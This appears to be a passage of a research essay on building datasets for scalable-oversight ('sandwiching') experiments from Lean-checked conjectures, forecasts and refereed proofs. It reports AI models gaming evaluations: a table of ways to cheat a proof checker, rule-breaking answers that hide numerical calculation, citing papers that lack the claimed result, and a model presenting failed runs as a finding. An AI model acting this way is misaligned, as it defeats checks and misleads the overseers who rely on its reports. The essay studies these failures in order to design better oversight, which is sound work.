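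Answering most open questions in mathematics requires proving a general statement, so there is no object to check. A proof checker can verify the proof if someone writes it in a language such as Lean, where every step is explicit. Lean's kernel, the small program at its core, tests whether each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. People still have to check that the formal statement matches what the mathematician meant, but they don't have to read the proof.

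Researchers can check answers to questions on almost any subject against later events, if they write the questions before the outcome is known. They can also use laboratory results, for example by asking whether a newly designed protein will bind to its target, then making the protein and measuring the binding. The measurement may be wrong, but it won't contain a misconception copied from a textbook, as an answer key might.

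### FrontierMath Erdős

The mathematician Paul Erdős posed many hundreds of problems, which Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester catalogs on a website. In August 2026, 652 were open. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) turned 65 of these into 68 conjectures for AI models to prove or disprove in Lean. Bloom chose problems whose solution would be worth a paper in a high-level journal if a person had found it. Many of the Erdős problems that AI had solved earlier were obscure, and their solutions were small changes to well-known techniques.

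Each model gets one attempt at each conjecture, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can use Lean, other mathematical software and a collection of 476,000 papers dated up to 2022. Proving either the conjecture or its negation counts as success, so a model can still succeed if the conjecture is false.

A model that can't find a proof might try to get an invalid one accepted. FrontierMath Erdős checks proofs with Comparator, a program that the organization that develops Lean designed for cases where the submitter may be cheating.

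| Possible cheat | What stops it |
|---|---|
| Altering the model's own copy of Lean or of the conjecture | Only the text of the proof leaves the model's workspace |
| Hiding code that runs while Lean compiles the proof | Comparator compiles it in a sandbox and decides outside it |
| Proving a similar but easier theorem | The statement must be identical to a trusted copy |
| Redefining a term so that the conjecture becomes trivial | Every definition behind the statement must match the trusted one |
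| Assuming the result, or leaving a gap in the proof | Comparator allows only Lean's three standard axioms |
| Switching off or bypassing the kernel | Comparator runs the whole proof through the kernel again |

After this, a false pass would need a fault in the kernel, Comparator or the sandbox. Separately, the formal statement might not match the original problem, and Comparator can't detect that.

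A pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 conjectures, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 resolved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture in the same run, but Adamczewski and Bloom didn't count it because the disproof cost $405 at Astra's real prices. OpenAI hadn't published those prices at the time, so the software had metered Astra's spending at roughly half the real rate.

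That third conjecture is the first on Bloom's list and dates from 1931. It concerns sets of n whole numbers in which no two different selections have the same sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. Erdős asked whether the largest number must be at least some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Astra proved that the largest number can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2ⁿ.

With larger budgets and more attempts, Astra resolved five of the 68 at a total cost of over $220,000. It disproved one in all six attempts but proved two others in only one of three attempts. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by October 29, many of them in a single OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs. Most of these solutions came from outside the benchmark, so they don't change any model's score.

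The scores probably understate what the models can do, because finding an argument and formalizing it are separate tasks. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites another Erdős problem, the unit distance conjecture. An OpenAI model resolved it in an 18-page proof, but the formal version took 1.2 million lines of Lean, mainly because the proof relied on a deep result that nobody had formalized yet. The First Proof project (2026) avoids formalization by having thirty experts grade written proofs, but this makes checking the answers depend on experts again.

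### Three other sets of open problems

HorizonMath and FrontierMath: Open Problems both need a generator-verifier gap. OEIS Open, like FrontierMath Erdős, uses Lean.

| Set | Size | What settles an answer | Problems that may have no solution | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HorizonMath | 113, of which 10 already had solutions | A program, plus a language model that enforces the rules | Some | 11.5% |
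| FrontierMath: Open Problems | 50 in July 2026 | A separate program for each problem | Probably 10–40% | No percentage score |
| OEIS Open | 492 | Lean | Very few | 30%, or 44% on a sample with a larger budget |
| FrontierMath Erdős | 68 | Lean | Very few | 3% |

Many HorizonMath problems require an exact formula for a number that researchers can so far only approximate. In *Measuring AI Progress Toward Mathematical Discovery with Automatic Verification*, Wang, Motwani and colleagues (2026) accept a formula if it matches the known value to as many as 20 decimal places. Such a match is strong evidence but not a proof. It is also easy to fake, for example by hiding a numerical calculation inside the formula, so a language model screens the answers for forbidden operations.

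GPT-5.6 Sol, working through OpenAI's coding tool with one attempt per problem, gave 50 answers that matched numerically but broke the rules. Without the screening, its score would have been about 44 points higher. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the screening may both admit loopholes and reject valid answers. This would be a serious weakness in an oversight experiment, because the ground truth would again depend partly on a model's judgement. The best model solved 13 problems, including seven of the ten with known solutions and six of the 103 unsolved ones (about 6%).

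The problems in FrontierMath: Open Problems have no recorded solutions, unlike those in FrontierMath's Tiers 1 to 4. Mathematicians proposed them, and each comes with its own program for checking answers. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the programs' makers test them on variants of the problem that have already been solved. Epoch AI removed two problems in July 2026 because their checkers would not have recognized correct solutions reliably enough. It removed a third in September because it was no longer confident that there was a counterexample small enough for the checker to handle.

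The third removal shows a general limit of checking by program. A program can confirm that a proposed object has the required properties, but it usually can't confirm that no such object exists. Epoch AI estimates from rough guesses about each problem that at least 10% of the set is unsolvable, and hopes the share is below 40%. If a model correctly argued that one of these problems had no solution, the checker couldn't mark the argument right. In Lean, the model could prove the negation, unless Lean's axioms can neither prove nor disprove the conjecture.

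OEIS Open has the most problems and the highest scores. Its conjectures come from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences. *OEIS Open* (Adamczewski, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 resolved 147 of the 492 conjectures with a budget of $50 each. Claude Fable 5 resolved 44 of a random sample of 100 with $200 each. Most of these conjectures have probably had little attention from mathematicians. That makes the results less impressive as mathematics, but it doesn't matter for testing overseers, which requires a good supply of right and wrong arguments.

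Even Lean checkers can give different verdicts on the same proof. The 147 passes came from an older program, SafeVerify. When Adamczewski ran the submissions through Comparator, it rejected the proofs of five conjectures whose formal statements had an unusual defect. It also accepted two proofs that SafeVerify had run out of computing resources to check, which brought the total to 144. A difference of three in 492 is tiny compared with the disputes over Humanity's Last Exam, but it is a reason to run both checkers before using the verdicts to score people.

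### Questions that events settle

The forecasting site Metaculus has compared teams of AI forecasters with professional human forecasters since 2024. In the second quarter of 2025, the bots trailed the professionals by 20 points per question. Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) reports that the gap had narrowed to 1.25 points by spring 2026 and was 0.26 in the summer. The summer gap could easily be due to chance (p = 0.935). The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* describes a similar result from a separate contest against people with exceptional forecasting records.

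In mid-2025 these questions would still have suited Cotra's original design, since the professionals were clearly ahead. As a team they no longer are, although four of the ten still beat every individual bot in the summer. Unlike GPQA, Metaculus still had a standard of truth after the models caught up, because the outcome of an event doesn't depend on the forecasters' skill.

Forecasts are harder to score than proofs, though. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and the event doesn't happen, the model may still have been right. Researchers therefore score many forecasts together, often with the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Lower scores are better.

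Suppose a model correctly gives each event a 70% chance, and an overseer who distrusts it says 60%. The overseer's score will be worse by only 0.01 on average, while chance varies the difference on a single question by about 0.09. About 340 independent questions would be needed for the average difference to be two standard errors from zero. Larger mistakes take fewer questions to detect, but a forecasting experiment still needs many more questions than one in which each answer is either right or wrong.

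### Hiding the checker from the overseer

A set of this kind becomes a sandwiching experiment when the overseer has to decide without the checker:

1. Choose questions that the checker can settle and whose answers the overseers don't know.
2. Have the model write an informal argument for its answer, in ordinary language.
3. Show the overseer the question and the argument, with whatever help the oversight method allows. Withhold the checker, its verdict and any formal proof.
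4. Record whether the overseer accepts the answer, and how confidently.
5. When all the decisions are in, score them against the checker's verdicts.

When answers can be checked without an expert, no expert has to outscore the model. The ordering test no longer needs the expert baseline, one of its four scores, but the overseer's assisted score must still beat both their unaided score and the model's. Without the experts' score, researchers lose a realistic target for overseers. A checker provides only a ceiling of 100%, which may be out of reach for anyone working from an informal argument.

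If the method also trains the model, the checker has to stay out of training as well. Kenton and colleagues used the correct answers only for evaluation. This separation is harder to enforce when someone else trained the model. For example, OpenAI has bought access to the checking programs for FrontierMath: Open Problems, and a model trained against a checker could learn its loopholes along with the mathematics.

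#### Why a 3% success rate is a problem

Suppose a model writes an argument for each of the 68 conjectures in FrontierMath Erdős, and two of the arguments are right. An overseer who rejects all 68 without reading them is correct about the 66 wrong ones and scores 97%. A second overseer reads carefully and accepts both right arguments, but also accepts seven wrong ones, making 61 correct decisions and scoring 90%. The careful overseer scores lower, even though only that overseer would have accepted a discovery.

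Let p be the share of the model's arguments that are right, t the share of right arguments the overseer accepts, and f the share of wrong arguments the overseer accepts. Compared with rejecting everything, the overseer gains pt by accepting right arguments and loses (1 − p)f by accepting wrong ones. The overseer therefore does better only if t/f is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is hard to achieve when p is small. GPQA Diamond has the opposite problem, since accepting everything scores 96.3%.

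| Arguments | Share right | Score for rejecting everything | t/f needed to beat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Erdős | 3% | 97% | 33 |
| OEIS Open, $50 per conjecture | 30% | 70% | 2.3 |
| OEIS Open sample, $200 per conjecture | 44% | 56% | 1.3 |
| Balanced set | 50% | 50% | 1 |

The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of right and wrong arguments. With 50 of each, the results might look like this:

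| Overseer | Right arguments accepted | Wrong arguments accepted | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects everything | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| Accepts everything | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Reads the argument alone | 40 | 30 | 60% |
| Also reads a critic's reply | 42 | 12 | 80% |

The critic raises the score by 20 points, about three standard errors if the cases are independent. But the score of 80% would be misleading on its own. At the same acceptance rates, the last overseer would accept about 16 of the 66 wrong arguments in the original set of 68, along with one or two right ones. Researchers should therefore report t and f separately, so that readers can calculate the outcome at the success rate they care about.

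FrontierMath Erdős can't supply such a set by itself. Its benchmark run cost about $10,000 per conjecture resolved, while a typical success by Claude Opus 4.8 on OEIS Open cost about $10. Even if every failed attempt on OEIS Open used its full $50, the total would be less than $130 per success. Researchers could take settled conjectures from OEIS Open, ask several models to argue about each one, and keep one right and one wrong argument per conjecture, so that an overseer can't score well by guessing which conjectures looked too hard for the model.

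The wrong arguments also have to look like the right ones. On HorizonMath, GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest setting used an average of about 40,000 tokens on wrong answers and 18,000 on right ones. An overseer who could see how long the model had worked would have a useful clue about which answers were wrong, without following any of the mathematics.

#### A missing formal proof is not a wrong argument

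The example above counts every argument without a formal proof as wrong. This would be unfair in a real experiment, because a model may have a correct argument but run out of money before it finishes the Lean version. If the $300 limit had been strictly enforced, Astra's disproof of the first Erdős conjecture would have counted as a failure, and an overseer who correctly accepted the argument would have lost a point.

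It is safer to use only conjectures that have a checked formal proof or disproof, and to ask the overseer whether each conjecture is true. The formal proof settles that question regardless of who wrote it. A model can still reach the right conclusion through a bad argument, and checking someone else's proof won't reveal the flaw. To score judgements of the argument itself, researchers would need the model to formalize its argument and a person to confirm that the two versions match.

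People may be able to judge arguments that they couldn't have produced. *Hard2Verify* (2025) offers some support for this from AI models, which checked the steps of their own solutions to hard mathematics problems. On most problems, they judged a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving. Approving every step would have made the two shares equal, so the models did better than blind approval. But rejecting every step would also beat blind approval where most steps are wrong, so the comparison is weaker evidence of skill than it looks, for the same reason that 97% is on FrontierMath Erdős.

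### Cotra's objection to exact scores

Cotra deliberately left tasks with automatically checkable answers out of the original proposal. In Go, the rules determine who has won, and that signal is enough to train a model to play better than any person, without anyone judging individual moves. Cotra thinks the difficult part of supervision is in tasks such as health advice, which have no simple score and where people's opinions are the only signal available. Lean problems therefore seem like the kind of task to avoid, since software can check the proofs.

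The reply is that the overseer's information is what matters. Someone reading an argument about prime numbers without access to Lean is in much the same position as a patient reading a diagnosis. Both have a confident explanation from a model that knows more than they do and must decide whether to believe it. The checker becomes available only after they decide, as the experts did in Bowman and colleagues' design.

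This reply works best for forecasts. Nobody can look up next month's election result, so the overseer really doesn't know the answer. It works less well for problems with a generator-verifier gap, because an overseer who can program could write a checker in an afternoon. Researchers would have to forbid that, and the experiment would then measure how people cope with an artificial ban. Informal proofs fall in between. An overseer could in principle translate the argument into Lean, but translating a long proof is far more work than reading it.

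The reply also doesn't answer part of the objection. Cotra was concerned about models that can give better answers than they do, as GPT-3 could on medical questions. Developers can train models directly on tasks with an exact score, so models are less likely to underperform on those tasks or to learn to favor pleasing answers over correct ones. Hiding the checker from the overseer doesn't undo that training. A model's mistakes in a mathematical argument may therefore reflect the limits of its ability more often than its mistakes in business or medical advice do.

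Some oversight methods may also look better on mathematics than they would on other tasks, because a critic can point to a particular line in a proof and show that it doesn't follow. Advice to a patient often depends on how to weigh several reasonable considerations, so there may be no single line that a critic can show to be wrong. A method that fails on mathematics with the checker hidden is unlikely to do better on vaguer tasks, so these experiments are more useful for ruling methods out than for approving them.

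### Narrow subjects, slow answers and faithful statements

The available problems cover a small part of what people will want models to do. Epoch AI acknowledges that FrontierMath: Open Problems favours questions about constructing things, mostly in combinatorics and number theory, and that AI may be especially good at these. Seven of the problems in FrontierMath Erdős concern a single kind of number set. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, proposed 37% of the conjectures in OEIS Open. Many overseers would also need some mathematical training to follow the arguments, which limits who can take part.

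Forecasting covers far more subjects, but the answers arrive late. An experiment on questions about the coming year takes a year, by which time the model it tests will be out of date. Short-term questions give faster results but leave out the slow developments that people often most want to predict. Open mathematical problems can take even longer. At the end of October, 51 of the 68 Erdős conjectures still had no solution, so they couldn't be used to score anyone.

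Problems that already have solutions avoid the wait, but an overseer may be able to look up the answer. Even specialists don't always know which problems are open. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten unsolved Erdős problems. In fact, it had found existing papers that Bloom, who runs the catalog, didn't know about. Overseers should work without a search engine, or with access only to papers published before the first solution.

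Solutions will also end up in the training data of later models. This is a bigger problem for ranking models than for testing overseers, because an overseer still has to decide whether to believe a memorized argument. But a model that has memorized the solutions will make fewer mistakes, so researchers will again run short of wrong arguments.

Finally, the formal statement has to match the question the overseer reads. AI wrote 18 of the 68 statements in FrontierMath Erdős. Bloom reviewed them, and Epoch AI was still looking for more experts to review them at launch. An AI agent also wrote the statements in OEIS Open. People had reviewed 44 that an earlier system resolved and found no mismatches, but Adamczewski did no further checks and expects some of the 492 statements to be wrong.

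Faulty statements are likely to be easier to resolve than faithful ones, so they will be overrepresented among the settled conjectures used in an experiment. Suppose that 25 of the 492 statements are faulty, about 5%, and that models resolve 15 of them. Those 15 would make up about 10% of the 147 resolved conjectures. An overseer who correctly judged the original conjecture could then be marked wrong whenever the faulty version had a different answer. Under the limit for answer keys, an error rate of 10% could distort the gap between two overseers by as much as 20 points. Someone who knows both the mathematics and Lean therefore has to compare each statement with its original before the experiment begins. This still requires an expert, but only to read a few lines per problem, and the model's skill at proving things doesn't make that reading harder.

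## Building replacement sets on harder questions and stronger experts

Researchers can use programs, proof checkers and later events to settle only some kinds of question. They still need people who know more than the model to build new sandwiching sets for most of science and for professional work. Researchers can look for specialists in narrower fields, assign several to each question and give them days instead of minutes. They can also collect questions whose writers know the answers from unpublished work, or have professionals grade whole pieces of work by hand.

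### Narrower specialists, panels and more time

For *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) collected 50 unpublished problems from specialists in theoretical physics, in areas from fluid flow to quantum gravity. They estimate that a typical problem would take a world expert about a day or less without AI, and experts in neighbouring specialties considerably longer. They doubt that any physicist could attempt more than a fraction of the set. Similarly, a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the right branch of mathematics several hours, and the hardest ones take several days, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*.

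An expert baseline is hard to measure on such questions because it should come from specialists who neither wrote nor checked them. Chandra and colleagues think that, before AI agents could help, few people had both the physics and the numerical skills for one of their problems, about a string-shaped black hole. The experts also need enough time. Someone who gets half an hour for a problem that takes a day will fail it, and the comparison with the model will mean little. At a day per question, one expert would need 200 working days to answer a 200-question set.

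Having several experts vote on each question improves accuracy less than one might expect. Suppose each expert has a 70% chance of being right, about what OpenAI's experts scored on GPQA Diamond, and their errors are independent. A majority of three is right 78% of the time, and a majority of five 84%. A majority vote would need 19 experts per question to beat GPT-6 Astra's 96.3%. But if the experts discuss the question, and whoever is right can prove it to the others, three are enough, because at least one of them is right 97% of the time. All these figures are optimistic, since some questions are hard for everyone. Still, researchers who can afford three experts per question should probably have them discuss their answers instead of only voting.

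### The author's advantage

Someone who builds a question from a result they already have can know the answer without being able to solve the question from scratch. In *First Proof Second Batch* (Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026), the mathematician Richard Schwartz described an extreme case. He had recently proved that a paper Möbius band, a strip twisted once and joined at the ends, must be more than √3 times as long as it is wide. The new problem asked for a similar result about bands made of triangles that can stretch and shrink. Schwartz expected a good graduate student who knew the earlier proof to solve the problem fairly quickly, while someone who didn't know the proof might need years. The original question had been open for almost 50 years, and Schwartz had worked on it on and off for about four.

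This could restore the upper side of a sandwich, because the question's author would know the right answer even if every expert taking the test scored below the model. How long the advantage lasts depends on what the author knows that the model doesn't.

Most contributors to TheoPhysEval adapted a problem from one of their recent papers, for example by changing parameters. They could reuse their old code, whereas anyone else had to find the paper, reconstruct the calculation and modify it. On the black hole problem, this took one of the original paper's authors about a day, and Chandra and colleagues think other experts would have needed several. Contributors mostly save labour this way, which gives them little advantage over a model that has read the paper and works quickly. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of the 50 answers right, at an average cost of $2.33 per problem.

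| Agent | Right answers with web access | Right answers without it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 | 46 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 | 31 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 | 25 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 | 26 |

Removing web access made little difference, although many of the problems depend on formulas from the literature. Chandra and colleagues infer that the models have memorized much of that literature. Schwartz's advantage disappeared in the same way. Three of the four AI systems that attempted the Möbius problem solved it, all by translating the published proof. Two reused the labels in Schwartz's paper without citing it.

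The one physics problem that no agent solved gives the question writer a different kind of advantage. The solver is given a curve and must find a differential equation that would produce it. The writer can start from the equation and compute the curve, while the solver has to work backwards. Anyone can check a proposed equation by solving it and comparing the curves. A set of these problems would therefore have a generator-verifier gap, and graders wouldn't need the writer's knowledge. Chandra and colleagues say it should be possible to write more problems like this. However, this one's solution also depends on some play on the terms in the prompt, so the agents' failure on it is weak evidence that models find such problems hard.

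Questions based on unpublished ideas may last longer. Larry Guth gave First Proof a proposition about maps between four-dimensional boxes, from an unpublished paper that Guth began as a postdoc. Guth had originally spent about two weeks proving it, using a third of his working time. No AI system made substantial progress on it in the June 2026 test.

Contributors can also be wrong about their own questions. Chandra and colleagues at first marked several more of GPT-6 Astra's answers as mistakes, but when they went back to the contributors, they found subtle errors in the original solutions. Once the contributors had corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right. This check would have missed any mistake that Astra shared with a contributor, because their answers would have matched. A second expert therefore still needs to solve each question independently, even if the contributor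 has already solved it.

A correct final answer also doesn't guarantee a sound argument. *LLMs Can Tackle High Energy Theoretical Physics, yet Gaps Remain* (2026) introduces QFT-Bench, a set of 75 problems in quantum field theory, and finds that models sometimes reach the right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it. If overseers read the reasoning, scoring them against an answer key could count them wrong for rejecting a bad argument that reaches the right answer.

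GPT-6 Astra makes almost no mistakes on TheoPhysEval for a supervisor to catch, but DeepSeek's agent got 27 answers right and 23 wrong. Physicists from neighbouring specialties could judge its solutions, with the contributors' corrected answers as the key. On the black hole problem, two of the weaker agents, Gemini and GLM, copied formulas from a paper about five dimensions into a problem about four. A physicist from another field might miss this mistake, though a specialist would probably notice it at once.

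### Proofs that referees grade

First Proof tests AI systems on research mathematics that people have solved but not published. The systems have to write proofs and mathematicians have to read them, so there is no answer key in the usual sense. Anyone could submit solutions to the first round, in February 2026, and discuss them online. The Harvard Mathematics Department reports that the organizers found some solutions nearly impossible to vet.

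For the second, more formal round, Abouzaid and colleagues chose ten problems, each with a human proof of at most eight pages. The contributors had agreed to keep the problems away from AI systems, except for services that retain no data. Another expert had refereed each human proof, and several leading models had failed every problem in preliminary tests. Four AI systems then had 24 hours to solve all ten without help. They produced 39 solutions, one fewer than planned because of a technical fault.

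Thirty referees graded the solutions. At least two graded each one, without knowing which system had written it. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. The referees could treat a mathematical gap as minor only if they were confident that a specialist could fix it without anyone checking the fix. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing solution. On two others, the best solution needed major revisions.

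A referee can give credit for work that isn't in the answer key. One problem involves coins that each land heads with probability p and have weights adding up to 1. The task is to find the values of p for which the total weight of the heads is at least p with probability at least p. The contributors' proof covers only values of p up to 10⁻⁴⁶. An AI system called ProofCouncil missed what the contributors considered their main idea, a connection to an older conjecture. But it proved the inequality for an infinite family of larger values, apparently a new result, and the referees passed its answer.

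Knowing one correct proof makes it easy for a problem's author to check a similar one, but this advantage ends when the argument is completely different and a referee has to judge it on its merits. One system solved a problem about random equations with a proof that differed from the human one and impressed the referees. As models get better, referees will more often have to judge unfamiliar arguments from a better mathematician than themselves, which puts them in the overseer's position.

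The wrong solutions would make good material for testing overseers. Abouzaid and colleagues report that the systems often explained routine steps in great detail and hurried over the hardest ones, sometimes appealing to "standard arguments" or citing papers that didn't contain the claimed result. Overseers need to be able to catch a gap at the crucial step of a polished proof, and these solutions contain such gaps without anyone having planted them.

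First Proof ran a third round in October 2026 with ten new problems and five AI systems. The 2026 paper *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* reports that ProofCouncil solved nine, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Anthropic's Siege three, and Humanize, which uses an open-weight model, none. Between them, the systems solved all ten. Wrong solutions now lost points, and Siege abstained on five problems.

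That makes 23 correct solutions out of at most 45, close to the even split that works best for testing overseers. The balance is a little misleading, because all of Humanize's solutions were wrong, and an overseer who learned to recognize its writing could reject them without checking them. Excluding Humanize, 23 of at most 35 are correct.

Researchers can reuse this work without repeating it. According to First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026), the organizers publish the AI solutions and the referees' reports along with the human proofs. A study could show the AI solutions to mathematicians from other fields, give half of them the oversight method being tested, and score everyone's judgments against the referees' verdicts. However, the two rounds together provide at most 84 solutions, and the mathematicians would have to work without web access because the verdicts are online.

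### Whole pieces of professional work

Experts may keep their lead longer on work that has no single right answer. Epoch AI tests models on tasks its own staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing charts, and grades the results by the standard it expects of employees. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (October 2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 met 65% of the requirements on average. They stress that meeting 65% of them still means failing the task, because a manager would reject or revise every result.

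The failures are often errors of judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs produced nothing. It then presented these empty runs as a major finding about the models' abilities. An overseer who read only the summary could easily accept that conclusion, while an experienced researcher would check the setup.

A November follow-up, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), tested six recent models and found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models reached a contractor's standard at analyzing a data center. On research tasks, models tended to settle for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the important findings.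 They also preferred their own output to better human work, which is a good reason to keep human graders.

This test is the closest of the recent ones to the original sandwiching design. The people judging the work can do it better than the model, and they can inspect the whole result instead of comparing one answer with a key. An outsider who has never run such a study could serve as the overseer. But Epoch AI is both the employer and the judge, and its standard is a requirement rather than a measured expert baseline. An oversight study should also have the graders mark other employees' work without knowing who did it. If they failed a quarter of that work, E would be well below 100%.

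Experts' lead over AI models is shrinking even here. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic charting task because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that the newest models complete substantially more projects than their predecessors on the Remote Labor Index, which compares AI work on real freelance projects with what a paid professional delivered.

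### How long the harder tiers lasted

Humanity's Last Exam and the hardest tier of FrontierMath were both attempts to stay ahead of the models with harder questions and better experts.

| Question set | First score | Latest score | Time between them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% (January 2025) | 74.2%, with tools (November 2026) | 22 months |
| HLE-Diamond | – | 68% (October 2026) | – |
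| FrontierMath Tier 4 | About 5% (July 2025) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months |
| QFT-Bench | Above 95% (October 2026) | Same | None |
| TheoPhysEval | 98% (October 2026) | Same | None |

The 8% on Humanity's Last Exam comes from the paper by Phan and colleagues that introduced the exam, and the 74.2% is Anthropic's figure for Claude Fable 5.2. If faulty recorded answers limit a perfect model to about 85%, as the makers' review implies, Fable 5.2 has only about 10 points left to gain. The makers have since released HLE-Diamond, a refined set of 1,000 questions, on which Artificial Analysis measured Claude Opus 5.5 at 68%. That score isn't directly comparable with Fable 5.2's 74.2%, because the models and questions differ.

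FrontierMath Tier 4 launched later and with harder problems, but models mastered it sooner. In September 2026, the news outlet QbitAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, which OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* rounds to 98%. The revised tier has 41 private problems, so Astra missed one. The first models scored 5% on the uncorrected version, where 19 of 50 problems were faulty. Even if they had missed every faulty problem, they would have scored only about 8% on the sound ones, so the corrections explain little of the rise.

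A high score on a hard benchmark doesn't show when the model overtook the experts. Nobody is an expert in all of the hundred-odd subjects in Humanity's Last Exam, and a FrontierMath problem may take a specialist days. The model could have overtaken most specialists working without preparation long before it approached the maximum score. In physics, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had experts regrade the field's leading benchmarks and found faulty evaluations and models close to saturating the benchmarks.

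The useful period for an oversight study is shorter than the table suggests, because the study needs many right and many wrong answers. Suppose the model must be right between 20% and 80% of the time. If scores on Tier 4 had risen steadily, the best models would have spent about nine months in that range. Nine months is enough for a study that is ready to start, but tight for one that still has to recruit overseers and choose its methods.

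### What a sandwiching set can give up

In a May 2026 article for Epoch AI, Greg Burnham argues that new reasoning benchmarks have to give up at least one of four properties that older ones shared: text-only questions, tasks that experts could finish in a few hours, answers that were easy to grade, and experts who did better than models. Burnham was writing about measuring models. A sandwiching set also needs the model to outperform its overseers, so giving up some of these properties works less well there.

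Adding images to questions can make them harder for models than for laypeople. Burnham's colleagues laid out the parts of an IKEA kit and asked models which step of the manual first used each part. The best model scored about 40%, while people seemed able to do the task in well under half an hour. This works as a benchmark but not as a sandwiching experiment, where the layperson overseeing the model should be worse at the task than the model is. Medical scans or engineering drawings would be more suitable, provided that the model reads them better than a layperson but worse than a specialist.

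Longer tasks fit the purpose well because people will want to hand over work that they don't have time to check in full. But it is hard to get enough of these tasks. In a test with only 39 items, the size of First Proof's second round, an overseer's score has a standard error of about 8 points, so all but large differences between two methods could be due to chance. Researchers can get more data by asking overseers about several separate claims from each long task, but mistakes within one piece of work often have a common cause.

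Easy grading is the most natural requirement to drop. Cotra wanted fuzzy tasks from the start, and Bowman and colleagues replaced expert evaluators with an answer key mainly to save money. Burnham recommends using institutions where people already judge one another's work. For example, the official judges of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad graded AI solutions by the same criteria as the contestants'. Burnham also suggests law reviews, conference prizes and short-story contests. These have experienced judges, but an oversight study would need a record of every mistake in the entries, which a prize committee may not keep because its job is to pick winners.

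Researchers can do without experts who outperform the model only if something else settles the answer, such as a proof checker on open mathematical problems. If a task needs human judgement and the model is better at it than the judges, nobody can tell whether the overseer was right. Having experts write the questions partly solves this, because a question's author can know its answer even if the model is better in general.

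### Are harder sets worth the cost?

Epoch AI's staff debated whether new benchmarks are worth the cost on the organization's podcast. Anson Ho presented the pessimists' case that a good benchmark can cost millions of dollars and may last a year or two, and that one that takes six months to build could be obsolete by the time it is ready. Tom Adamczewski replied that the value of knowing what AI can do is rising along with the cost of finding out, and that a team with the only unsaturated benchmark would have something very valuable. Burnham added that even a benchmark on which models score 100% on the day of release is useful, because it replaces a vague impression of progress with a number.

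Burnham's point holds for measuring models but not for overseeing them. If the best model has mastered a set at launch, its overseers have nothing to correct, however informative the score is. Adamczewski's own project, MirrorCode, shows how easily this can happen. It asks models to rebuild a program from its documentation and a working copy, without the source code. Adamczewski meant it to be very hard, but models had mastered many of the early tasks before its release.

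Other parts of their case apply to both purposes. Burnham recommends releasing a few hard questions first and moving on to another project if models solve them. Researchers can also do much of the work in parallel, and Adamczewski guesses that AI tools roughly double the speed of building a benchmark. First Proof comes close to working this way. Its second round took about three months from choosing problems to publishing results, and the project plans another round for January 2027.

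The main expense is expert time. Computing cost about $9,100 for all four systems in the second round and $36 for GPT-6 Astra's run in the third. The referees met for two days to grade the second round. If all 30 were there throughout, that is 60 days of expert time, or about a day and a half per solution. Grading 200 solutions with the same care would take about 300 days of expert time. That is expensive, but a well-funded project could afford it, and many studies can use the grades.

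For oversight, a series of small, carefully graded batches of questions is therefore better than one large set meant to last for years. As soon as each batch is ready, researchers should collect solutions from models of several strengths and have experts grade them while the experts can still find the mistakes. The saved solutions will remain usable after newer models have mastered the questions. But they will contain older models' mistakes, so a method that works on one batch needs testing again on the next.

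## Testing models and overseers without a trusted answer key

For some questions, no expert can give the answer and no program can check one. People may still be able to confirm that a step in an argument is wrong or that an option can't be right. Researchers have tried to build tests from these partial judgements and from answers to unsolved questions.

### An answer stands until a critic finds an error

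Checking one alleged mistake is often much easier than checking a whole solution. Someone who couldn't follow a 50-page proof may still be able to confirm that a counterexample refutes one of its lemmas. *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension* (Marro, Yu and colleagues, 2026) uses this difference in a method called Critique-Resilient Benchmarking.

A critique is a claim together with a witness, which is evidence of an error that someone can verify from a short excerpt of the answer. A verifier with a fixed budget of effort upholds the critique, rejects it or leaves it unresolved. An answer is critique-resilient if no critic in a given set produces a critique of it that the verifier upholds.

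Critics can make three kinds of claim. They can point to a specific error in the answer (incorrectness), argue that the answer leaves out too much for anyone to check it within the budget (obscurity), or argue that the question is ambiguous or contradictory (ill-posedness).

The test has two stages:

1. A model writes a question and its own answer. Every other model may attack both, and one upheld critique removes the question.
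2. Another model answers the question. The question's author then accepts this answer or attacks it.

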